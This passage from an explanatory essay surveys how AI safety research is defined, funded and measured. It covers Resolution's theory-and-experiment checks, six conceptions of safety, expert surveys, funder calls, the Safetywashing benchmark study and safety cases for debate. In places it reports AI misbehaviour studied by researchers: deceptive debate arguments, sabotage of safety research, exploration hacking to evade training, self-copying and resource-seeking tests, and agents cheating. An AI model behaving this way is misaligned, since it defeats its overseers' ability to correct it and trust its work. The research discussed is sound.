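Resolution proposes to catch false results by checking results against both theory and experiment. Theory suits automation because a proof can be checked step by step, whereas an experiment always needs interpretation. Irving expects AI agents to take over much of the work of proposing conjectures, proving them and searching for counterexamples, while people choose the definitions and the questions. Experiments would then test whether the theory describes real models. The founders accept that even a perfect proof will need these tests, because their mathematics will concern simplified cases.

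A second check can help a great deal, depending on how much its mistakes differ from those of the first. Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, of which 10 are sound, and the first check accepts all 10 but also 10% of the rest, or 99 false results. If the second check is equally good and errs independently of the first, it accepts only about 10 of those 99, and about half of the remaining results are sound. If instead a third of the 99 contain a flaw that both checks miss, at least 33 false results remain, and fewer than one in four of the remaining results is sound.

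Theory and experiment often go wrong in different ways. A proof cannot result from a lucky score, and experiments can expose a theory that leaves out something important, because it will often make a wrong prediction. Irving described a case from his time at OpenAI, before AI agents could do such work. Beth Barnes ran debates in which two people argued over the answer to a physics problem before a judge who did not know the answer. One winning tactic was to give a long, complicated argument for a false answer. Neither the honest debater nor the liar could find the mistake in it. Researchers could then describe the difficulty mathematically and see that it threatens every method in which AI systems help to supervise stronger ones, but they still have no good solution.

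In that case the filters worked as intended, since an experiment exposed a weakness that the theory of debate had missed, and theory showed how far it extended. But showing that a method is safe is harder than finding a reason to distrust it, as happened here, because theory and experiment can share a mistake in the definitions. If researchers define honesty wrongly, agents can prove theorems about the wrong property and run experiments that confirm them. The founders write that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems do not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers.

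The experiments, like those the companies run, also cannot use a superintelligent system. Irving proposes small experiments that imitate a problem he expects in stronger systems, and theory for questions that experiments cannot test. This should find some problems earlier, but it cannot show that there are no others. It also relies on researchers whose judgement is in doubt to decide which problems to imitate.

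Resolution's approach is therefore more likely to produce reliable warnings than reliable assurances. For example, a proof that a popular training method must fail under certain conditions could keep a company from relying on it, and other researchers could check the proof quickly. Irving also hopes that such results would persuade companies or governments to slow down.

How much people can check remains a limit. Each of the 1,601 methods in Chen and colleagues' study came with a short paper, and reading them all at half an hour each would take one person 20 working weeks. The benchmarks ranked the methods, so people needed to look closely at only a few. In research without a trusted benchmark, somebody experienced would have to read much more of the output, and the shortage of senior people would limit how much could be reviewed.

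Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment to measure how well reviewing works. One team would have an AI system hide errors in a set of research papers, and another team, with its own AI assistance, would try to find them. If reviewers found 60 of 100 planted errors, a funder would know that a large share of similar mistakes was getting through, and could compare different ways of checking. The test would not reveal much about mistakes that nobody had thought to plant, but it would cost very little compared with a $100m grant, and a funder could require it before paying for the next stage.

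## What researchers mean by safety

Some researchers think that both Resolution and the frontier companies worry about the wrong harms. Behind such disputes are different conceptions of safety, which give different answers to three questions:

- Which harms count? Some researchers include everything from an unfair loan decision to human extinction, and others only catastrophes.
- How much assurance is enough? A developer might be satisfied with a system that rarely fails, with tests that reveal no serious danger, or only with a theory that explains why the system will behave well.
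- What kind of work provides that assurance? It could be engineering, experiments, proofs, audits or laws.

People who agree on one question often disagree on another. For example, Resolution and Anthropic both warn of a catastrophe but call for different amounts of assurance against it.

### Five pieces of research

Five well-known pieces of work help to show where the conceptions differ.

1. Training on human feedback. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an AI system's behaviour and asked which they preferred. They trained a second model to predict these choices and used its predictions as the reward. Companies later used this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots.
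2. An interpretability study. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues worked out how some very small language models predict the next word.
3. A dangerous-capability test. In 2023 Megan Kinniment and colleagues tested whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. The agents managed only the easiest tasks.
4. A theorem about oversight. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei studied debates in which two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner. A judge with little time can normally settle only problems whose answers are quick to check, a class called NP. If both debaters argue perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, those a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. Theorists believe this class is much larger.
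5. A bias audit. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) cites all five, and its own broad definition of the field would cover them. Most other definitions would leave at least one out.

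### Six conceptions of safety

Many engineers use "safety" to mean the reliability of present systems. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology defines AI safety as machine learning research that finds the causes of unintended behaviour and develops tools to make systems "work safely and reliably". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, similarly focused on accidents caused by poor design. On this view, a system is safe enough when it rarely fails under the conditions in which people will use it.

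*Gender Shades*, an audit by Buolamwini and Gebru, belongs to a body of research that starts with social harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and misinformation. A system can be reliable on average and still fail one group of people badly, so researchers in this tradition want evidence about each group.

A third conception aims to keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low through testing and safeguards, which requires somebody to decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic said it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to letting an outside organisation check. *The Checklist*, by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, describes safeguards that become stricter as models improve, up to an "ASL-5" standard for broadly superhuman models.

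Resolution wants principled grounds, before training, for expecting a superintelligent system to be aligned. These could include an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough training and data. Theorists have proved such guarantees for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to prove them for neural networks either. It hopes to prove them under simplifying assumptions, then make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible.

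Others think safety depends on institutions and on how a model is used, as well as on the model itself. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this approach in 2023, borrowing from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies a machine together with the people and organisations around it. A model that is harmless as a writing aid might do harm if an employer lets it reject job applicants without review. On this view, safety work includes auditing how organisations use AI and setting rules about who is responsible for mistakes.

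Finally, some people think safety now requires not building superintelligent systems at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Christiano takes a milder position in lectures that Wiblin introduced for 80,000 Hours in late 2026. He considers the available fixes "promising but partial" and thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop later if they must.

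*AI Safety* (2024) goes further, arguing on philosophical grounds that partial safety measures are harmful. It compares AI development to a climber who is certain to fall. Equipment that delays the fall lets the climber get higher, which makes the fall worse. Similarly, if AI systems are bound to fail eventually, and safety measures let them become more powerful first, those measures increase the damage. Anyone who thinks researchers can prevent the failure altogether will reject the assumption that it is inevitable.

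The table applies the six conceptions to the five pieces of research. Most entries are inferences from the definitions, because few of these people have judged all five.

| Conception | Human feedback | Interpretability | Capability test | Debate theorem | Bias audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of present systems | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Preventing social harms | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
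| Testing and safeguards against catastrophe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Principled grounds before training | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Institutions and use | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Not building such systems | No | No | Partly | No | No |

People in the field have argued for years about whether RLHF was really safety research, since it also made chatbots into valuable products. Anthropic believes it was, because later safety methods built on it and better-behaved models can help with alignment research. Resolution's founders see most methods of this kind as reactive. The methods may work well, but they give no indication of when they will stop working.

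The capability test is also disputed. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* supports such tests but classes them as governance, because they gain time without solving the technical problem. Someone who wants to stop development could cite a worrying result as evidence, but the test itself would not make any model safer.

Olah (2021) argued in *Interpretability* that auditors who could read a network's internal workings might find problems nobody had anticipated, whereas an ordinary test looks for a problem somebody has already thought of. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is more doubtful about interpretability, partly because its author expects alignment to come from trial and error, as most progress in deep learning has.

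These classifications affect who gets funding. Anthropic lists work on removing bias among its alignment research, but UK AISI restricted its Alignment Project to risks from misaligned systems. UK AISI would probably have rejected even a good proposal for another audit like Buolamwini and Gebru's.

### How hard people expect alignment to be

Much of the disagreement about assurance comes from different beliefs about how hard alignment is. Olah drew a scale of difficulty that runs from the steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to P versus NP. P versus NP is a mathematical question, unsolved since the early 1970s, about whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

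Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, applied the scale in late 2025 in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He writes that if developers only have to train away easily detected bad behaviour, alignment is no harder than building the steam engine, and he expects them to succeed. RLHF and good tests might then be nearly enough, but the problem could still go unsolved if companies release their systems without doing this training and testing.

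Hubinger thinks Apollo-level difficulty is still quite possible, because developers have barely encountered the conditions that would make alignment hard. People can still read what models do and judge it. Companies have also done little training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, in which a model earns more reward by gaining money and influence. In early 2024 he put the chance that such training would be catastrophic at 20 to 25%, and it remains his greatest concern. He therefore wants more research on interpretability and on overseeing systems smarter than people, as well as experiments on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned.

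One reader of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* replied that developers can fail many times and learn from each mistake, as bridge builders do. An aligned model could help align a slightly better one, which could then help align the next. The reader thought that Anthropic should continue but "the rest of us should go do something else". Hubinger agreed that using each model to help align the next was the main plan and might work, but he worried that a misaligned model could sabotage safety research and align its successor to itself.

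Hubinger also argued that capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap between each model and the one supervising it will widen. Another commenter pointed out that this depends on the unit. The length of task that AI systems can complete grows exponentially, but its logarithm grows linearly, as do some indices of benchmark scores. The growth curves do not settle the argument, because nobody knows which unit best measures how hard it is for one model to supervise the next.

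Olah's scale can be read in two ways. The first is as a measure of the total effort that alignment needs. NASA and its contractors put about 2.2 million person-years into all their work from 1961 to 1968, and Apollo took at most 60% of that, or about 1.3 million. The 600 technical safety researchers counted in 2025 would need over 2,000 years to match Apollo's total, although most of Apollo's workers were making and testing hardware. If alignment needs that much effort, the field needs far more people or a great deal of help from AI.

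The scale could instead describe the kind of problem. Engineers improved steam engines by trying them out, NASA planned backwards from a known goal, and P versus NP probably needs an idea that nobody has had. More staff would help in all three cases, but much less predictably in the last. *How hard a problem is alignment?* tries to calibrate the marks on the scale and compare them with recent progress. It concludes that researchers will "very likely not" finish in time.

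Anthropic's 2023 post divides the same range into three scenarios, each calling for different research:

- In optimistic scenarios, methods such as RLHF are already largely sufficient. The main dangers are misuse, job losses and shifts in international power, so research on social harms and institutions matters most.
- In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Interpretability and better oversight are then most valuable, and Anthropic expects its own research to have the most effect here.
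- In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than people. Safety researchers should then collect evidence of this and persuade the world not to build one.

Anthropic warns that a pessimistic scenario may look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. Leike similarly says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models are not yet superhuman.

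Published estimates of the chance of catastrophe reflect these beliefs but do little to test them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) takes its figures from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. The figures run from 0% for LeCun, through about 50% for Christiano and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100% for Yudkowsky. Such lists leave out the conditions attached to each number. In his 2026 lectures, Christiano compared the risk of an AI takeover to a coin flip, but only for the case where developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he called any such figure subjective.

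### What reviews and surveys have found

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh examined what published safety research is about. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed papers in November 2023, followed citations from 11 influential works, and kept 383 of the 2,783 papers they found, which they sorted into eight groups. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled or corrupted data. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, which included privacy and models whose workings nobody understands. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as an agent that resists correction, and included the few papers directly about existential risk.

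The review concludes that safety research is much broader than the prevention of existential catastrophe. This result follows partly from how papers were selected. To be included, a paper needed a term for AI and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in its title, abstract or keywords. These criteria admit many studies of classifiers that are robust to bad data but exclude an audit that mentions only bias and accuracy. The review also left out most unreviewed papers and the online forums where much research on catastrophic risk first appears. It is good evidence that many academics describe ordinary reliability work as safety, but it cannot show how the whole field divides its time.

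Reviews written for other purposes limit their scope differently. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) surveys safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It excludes general work on ethics and governance that has no clear link to a safety case.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives five of the statements, with the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each group.

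| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
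| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

If the same people answered both of the first two questions, at least a fifth of them thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people overstate those risks. So a general statement of concern reveals little about which research someone would support. The safety researchers differed most from the others on whether people could always switch AI off and whether the risks were overstated.

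Field found that the answers formed two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other treating future AI as an agent with drives of its own. Respondents who see a tool have good reason to concentrate on reliability and misuse, while those who expect an agent will want methods that still work if the AI resists them.

The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven responded, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that supported the study. Field cites a larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, which questioned thousands of authors. About 40% of them gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Both surveys predate the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems, and opinions may have changed since.

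Field suggests that many sceptics do not know the safety literature. About instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as resources or staying switched on, 63% of respondents knew only the name or nothing at all. People who knew the idea well were less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, which could explain some of the correlation. When Field gave respondents a short passage on AI risk, their opinions hardly changed. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result gives little support to the idea that better explanations would bring researchers into agreement.

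### One definition or several

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers to use a single broad definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They judge a definition by whether it explains what safety projects have in common and whether using it would help to reduce harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini mainly object to reserving the word "safety" for catastrophes caused by future systems. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) shows how common this meaning was, describing AI safety as a community that formed around fears of AI that could endanger humanity. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that small and large harms often have the same cause. For example, a language model's training text can lead it to produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb, so researchers working on one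 problem can learn from those working on the other.

They also point out that most technical safety research uses existing models. Two groups could run the same experiment, and only the one that claimed its results would apply to future systems would count as doing safety research. That claim may be plausible, but it adds nothing to the experiment. They fear that companies could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules on present harms.

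The definition still excludes research on whether those who control AI hold their power legitimately, and work that mainly seeks justice for people AI has already harmed. An audit like Buolamwini and Gebru's would count if it aimed to prevent further errors, but perhaps not if its only purpose was to win compensation.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that researchers on social and catastrophic harms should publish in the same places, that companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams, and that funders should consider projects that never mention catastrophe. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh add the political argument that if people think safety only means preventing extinction, those who doubt that risk may also oppose sensible precautions.

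The obvious worry is that research on catastrophes would lose priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would still come first if it reduced harm more than other work did, though they suspect it does not. But ranking projects this way requires an estimate of the risk, and researchers disagree about how large the risk is. Suppose a project would cut the chance of human extinction by a thousandth of its value. With eight billion people alive, it would save 400,000 lives on average if that chance is 5%, the bottom of the range that Transformer attributes to the researcher David Dalrymple. If the chance is one in 100,000, it would save 80. A bias audit or a medical safety check could easily do more good than the project at the lower risk, but almost certainly not at the higher one.

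A shared definition also leaves the other two questions open. It covers both the debate theorem and the capability test but does not settle whether a company that has passed the test may release its model. Because it classifies research by its aim, it also covers work that other safety researchers consider harmful. Someone who wants to prevent superintelligence could accept that Christiano and his colleagues developed RLHF to make AI safer and still wish they had not made chatbots so profitable.

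The broad definition is therefore most useful for deciding who should read one another's papers and attend the same conferences, because people who disagree about catastrophe can still use the same method to find the cause of a model's mistakes. The definition is much less useful for setting the goal of a joint programme between people who want to make superintelligence safe and people who want nobody to build it. If the programme produced a method that persuaded a company to build superintelligence, the first group would consider the programme a success, while the second would consider it a disaster.

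## Choosing and measuring research when the goal is disputed

A few hundred researchers can disagree about what safety means and still do their work, because each group picks its own questions. But the organisers of a programme that spends hundreds of millions of dollars must specify which subjects they will fund, rank proposals from strangers, set targets, and decide when to stop funding a line of work. All of these decisions favour some conceptions of safety over others.

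### How funders have drawn their scope

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40m over five months for technical safety research. The funder, now Coefficient Giving, listed 21 research areas and starred eight favourites, such as tests of whether monitoring would catch an AI system that tried to sabotage its developers. It warned that it would hold proposals in three other areas to a high standard. It also admitted that the list leaned towards subjects its own evaluators knew.

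UK AISI defined the scope of its Alignment Project by two questions about dangerous actions. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sets out the year's priorities for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and ends with a list of subjects the funder would not support.

| | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | UK AISI, 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual size of grants | $50,000 to $5m | £50,000 to £1m | up to $5m |
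| Main concern | AI systems with goals their developers did not intend | Misaligned systems that threaten collective security | Why AI systems fail to do what people intend, and how to measure and prevent it |
| How it sets priorities | 21 areas, some starred | Questions for each academic discipline | Three connected aims and a list of exclusions |
| Ideas outside the list | Possible, with lower priority | Welcome if they address either question | Welcome if they serve the same scientific aims |

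Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, as well as UK AISI, would probably have turned down another audit like *Gender Shades*. Such an audit fits none of Open Philanthropy's areas, and Schmidt Sciences excludes research on bias unless it bears on the agenda's questions.

The three funders disagree more about methods. Schmidt Sciences notes that most work on overseeing superhuman systems has been theoretical and wants experiments, while UK AISI asks for both theory and experiments. Open Philanthropy made jailbreaks a favourite topic, but Schmidt Sciences excludes searches for new jailbreaks unless they contribute to a general science of robustness. Schmidt Sciences also excludes filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and directs projects solely about interpretability to a separate programme.

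Some exclusions depend on forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the 21 areas, required research on jailbreaks to look for inputs that make a model competently pursue a forbidden goal. Hallucinations and honest mistakes did not qualify, because the funder expected them to disappear as models became more capable. Someone who thinks of safety as reliability could object that a hospital using AI this year cannot wait for later models.

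A published scope is also an imperfect guide to what a funder will support. One of the three areas with a high bar was entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. About a year later, Coefficient Giving awarded up to $160m to Resolution, whose founders want a theory of how to align it. The funder may have changed its mind, or it may prefer to assess such ambitious plans through long conversations instead of the 300-word summaries that the call required. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, the funder's technical team made more than $150m in grants in 2025, so the planned $40m would have been at most about a quarter of that total.

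### Ranking proposals, setting targets and stopping

UK AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria for first applications to the Alignment Project: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and the strength of the team and its budget. The full proposals were then assessed by a panel independent of the advisers who had helped the applicants. Each partner in the fund could also score the proposals by its own criteria, so the partners did not have to agree on everything first.

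The weight a panel gives each criterion can decide the result. Suppose a new theory of deception scores 5 for innovation and 2 for practical use, while a monitoring tool scores 3 and 5. The tool wins by 8 points to 7 if the criteria count equally, but the theory wins by 12 to 11 if innovation counts double. Someone who expects dangerous systems within two years and someone who thinks alignment needs a new idea could both defend their weights.

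UK AISI normally pays grants monthly in arrears, after researchers report on milestones. This suits a project that builds a dataset or runs a series of experiments. A theorist may work for six months without a result, so a funder who wants theory would have to accept milestones such as a failed proof and an explanation of why it failed.

Targets are easier to set for narrow problems. Open Philanthropy wanted methods that make a model forget dangerous information, such as how to build a biological weapon. It required researchers to test whether an attacker could recover the information with full access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Existing methods failed this test. People who disagree about superintelligence could still agree on whether a new method passed it.

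Funders sometimes stop supporting a subject for reasons that have little to do with results. On 7 February 2026, Coefficient Giving closed applications for its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting. Less than three weeks later, it announced that it was winding down its whole Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer of the proposed projects than planned. Funders could give researchers more warning by saying at the start which results would lead them to stop.

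### The Safetywashing study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general ability. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety. For example, a company could train a larger model and report its higher score on a safety benchmark where larger models always do better.

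The study had three main steps:

1. Ren and colleagues collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They put every test on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the tests on which the models differed most. Each model's capability score was *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂, where each *z* is its result on one test and each *w* is that test's weight. This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.
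3. They compared the models' order on the capability score with their order on each safety benchmark, after arranging every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

The comparison used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 − 6*D*/(*n*³ − *n*) when there are no ties, where *n* is the number of models and *D* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's capability and safety ranks. If five models, listed from most to least capable, rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth on safety, *D* is 4 and the correlation is 0.8. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

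Capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlated with them about as strongly was hardly distinct from them. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 0.4 as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
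| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers in conversation that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 0.29 |
| GCG | Resists jailbreaks generated by a computer | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
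| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks mainly followed model capability. Comparing scores with training compute instead gave similar results for the 21 models with available compute estimates. Sycophancy and dangerous knowledge got worse as models became more capable, so progress in AI would not have solved these problems by itself.

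A benchmark's subject was a poor guide to whether its scores rose with capability. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS tests whether a model recognises a moral consideration, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves. Scores on older robustness tests, which alter the wording of a question, tended to rise with capability, while scores on jailbreak tests did not.

Even the choice of formula could matter. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of it, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome. In its simplest form, a model that is right with probability *p* and always states confidence *c* gets

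(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

where lower is better. The first term measures calibration and the second falls as the model becomes very accurate. A model that is right 70% of the time and says so gets 0.21, while one that is right 95% of the time and says so gets 0.05, although both are perfectly calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. A measure based only on the first term had a correlation of 0.20.

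Ren and colleagues give one example of a company using a benchmark misleadingly. BBQ, a test of bias, includes questions with a clear answer as a comparison for its ambiguous ones. Scores on the clear questions have a correlation of 0.77 with capability, and BBQ's creators did not intend them to measure bias, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result. Ren and colleagues also suggest that researchers may describe capability work as safety work to win grants. This is plausible when safety funding is growing, but it is an argument from incentives.

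With 26 models, a correlation between about −0.39 and 0.39 could easily arise by chance, and models from the same family are not independent. Companies that train the largest models may also spend the most on safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability itself did not improve safety. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also correlate weakly with capability.

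A rank correlation also ignores the size of an improvement. If a model's failure rate fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 as it grew, the correlation could be perfect, but a bank that needed 1 in a million would still have a problem. So Ren and colleagues' advice to move effort away from problems that scale will fix works only if the fix is good enough and comes soon enough.

The case against GPQA and QuALITY is weaker than their high correlations suggest. Researchers often use such questions in scalable oversight experiments to measure whether a weak judge can find the right answer with help from a stronger model, which the stronger model's own score does not show. Ren and colleagues reply that much of this work has ended up only improving scores on questions and mathematics. A funder could address both points by paying for improvements in the judge's accuracy while the models stay the same.

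The study's figures are now out of date. Its most capable models are from early 2024, and Ren and colleagues warned that the meaning of benchmarks changes as models improve. Later work has followed their advice to measure safety separately from capability. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Safety Research* describes MASK, a 2025 test of whether models lie under pressure, in which larger models were more accurate but not more honest. CheatBench, from September 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat when honest work is difficult.

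The same idea now appears in a grant programme. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the AI company's training service. One suggested project would train a model in defensive computer security and measure how much more the training helps defenders than attackers. Training that helped both equally would count as no progress.

### Research that improves both safety and capability

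The Center for AI Safety does not pursue research that makes a model safer by improving its general capabilities. *Safetywashing* would add a similar rule to the definition of safety research, requiring it to pursue goals that measurements can distinguish from general progress. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition depends on a project's aim and contains no such test.

The rule gives a funder a simple reason to reject work that companies would do anyway. If a larger model will make fewer factual mistakes, its developer has strong commercial reasons to build it, so safety money would add little. The rule also makes it harder to present an ordinary product improvement as safety research.

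But some necessary safety work may also improve capability. A developer who learned to supervise an AI agent on tasks too complex for people to judge could use the same method to train it to do those tasks better. AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities* acknowledges that safety and capability are often connected and tells researchers to consider the side effects and favour work that advances safety more than capability. *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn't discussed more*, a forum post, goes further, arguing that each new kind of model may teach researchers a little about problems such as deception, and that these insights might add up to a solution.

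That argument could justify almost any work on AI, so a funder needs a stricter test. The funder could ask whether the safety benefit would arrive without the grant, and whether the grant would make the capability arrive much sooner. Suppose a method halves the chance of a serious failure each time someone uses a model, but makes the model so much more useful that people use it three times as often. The expected number of failures rises by half. If companies were about to make the model equally useful by another method, use would triple anyway, and the same research would halve the expected number of failures.

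The Center for AI Safety's own work shows how hard it is to apply a rule about capability. The center helped create Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index, which measure what AI systems can do. These benchmarks inform the public and do not directly improve any model, so they fit the rule. But Ren and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks act as competitions for developers, and a difficult capability test can become one too.

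### Splitting the goal with a safety case

A safety case sets out everything that must be true for a system to be safe enough for a particular use. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (2025), Jacob Pfau, then on UK AISI's alignment team, proposed using this structure to divide research among many groups and worked through the example of a system trained by debate.

| What must be true | Who could work on it | What remains unproven |
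|---|---|---|
| Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters | Theorists who design the rules of debate | A new set of rules relies on assumptions about how stable arguments are |
| Training has led the systems to that strategy | Specialists in learning theory and interpretability | The available proofs cover much simpler training problems than those of large models |
| The system stays safe when people use it many times | Theorists and people who test models | Nobody has a practical way to rule out a second, hidden aim |

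The second claim includes the problem of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain behaviour during training so that training cannot change it. A group could study this without knowing much about debate. If the debate method failed, the results might still help with another way of supervising AI, because any such method requires evidence that training worked. UK AISI says it wants to map alignment problems in this way and direct academic and industrial effort towards them.

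This approach has some of the benefits NASA got from dividing a spacecraft among contractors. It also allows researchers who disagree about what safety means to work on the same part of the research.

The division can fail if the list of parts leaves out something important. No group would be responsible for the missing part, so every group could succeed while the system remained dangerous. The parts can also fail to fit together. For example, a proof about debate may assume that training finds the best possible strategy, while the experiments show only that further training brings no visible improvement.

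Small doubts also add up. If a safety case depends on five claims and researchers are 95% sure of each, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 75%, or as high as 95% if the claims would all fail together. Somebody has to be responsible for the whole argument, with enough authority to tell a successful group that its result does not fit the argument.

Pfau's method also does not settle the main dispute. A safety case requires someone to decide which use and which harms it covers and how much risk is acceptable, and it cannot accommodate the view that nobody should build the system. People who hold that view could still help by looking for safety-case claims that no evidence can support.

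### One definition, a portfolio or separate funders

A single definition of safety lets a programme compare all proposals in one process and explain its choices to the public. But whoever writes the definition also decides what counts as safety for everyone who depends on the programme's funding. A narrow definition excludes rival conceptions, while one as broad as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's includes them but gives a panel no basis for comparing an audit with a theorem.

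A portfolio divides the budget between conceptions. Suppose a funder has $100m, thinks conception A is 60% likely to be right and B 40%, and expects the value of research to grow with the square root of the money spent on it. If *x* is the amount in millions that goes to A, the expected value is

0.6√*x* + 0.4√(100 − *x*)

This is highest, at 7.2, when A gets about $69m and B gets $31m. It is 6.0 if A gets everything, so the funder gains 20% by also supporting a view it thinks is probably wrong. If the thousandth researcher on a subject were as useful as the first, the funder should give everything to A. The case for a portfolio is therefore strongest in a large programme, where extra money for the favourite approach buys less and less.

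The calculation is valid only if success under one conception of safety does no harm under the other. That isn't true when one group wants to make superintelligence safe and the other wants nobody to build it. A funder could still support work that both groups would use, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and methods for checking that countries keep an agreement.

Open Philanthropy's 21 research areas covered a range of methods, including adversarial tests, interpretability and theory, but nearly all addressed misalignment. This range protects the funder if one method fails, but not if it is wrong about the main danger.

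When a field has separate funders, none of them has to choose research for the whole field. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a joint 2026 call managed by Schmidt Sciences, offered grants of up to $1m for research on risks that arise when AI systems interact. A specialist call like this can use reviewers who know the subject, and its proposals don't have to compete with work on jailbreaks or interpretability.

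Having several funders does not guarantee support for several conceptions of safety, however. The three calls from 2025 and 2026 came from different organisations, but each organisation would probably have turned down the same bias audit. Some funders also have far more money than others, and applicants lose time writing a new proposal for each one. Some research can go unfunded because every funder assumes that another will pay for it.

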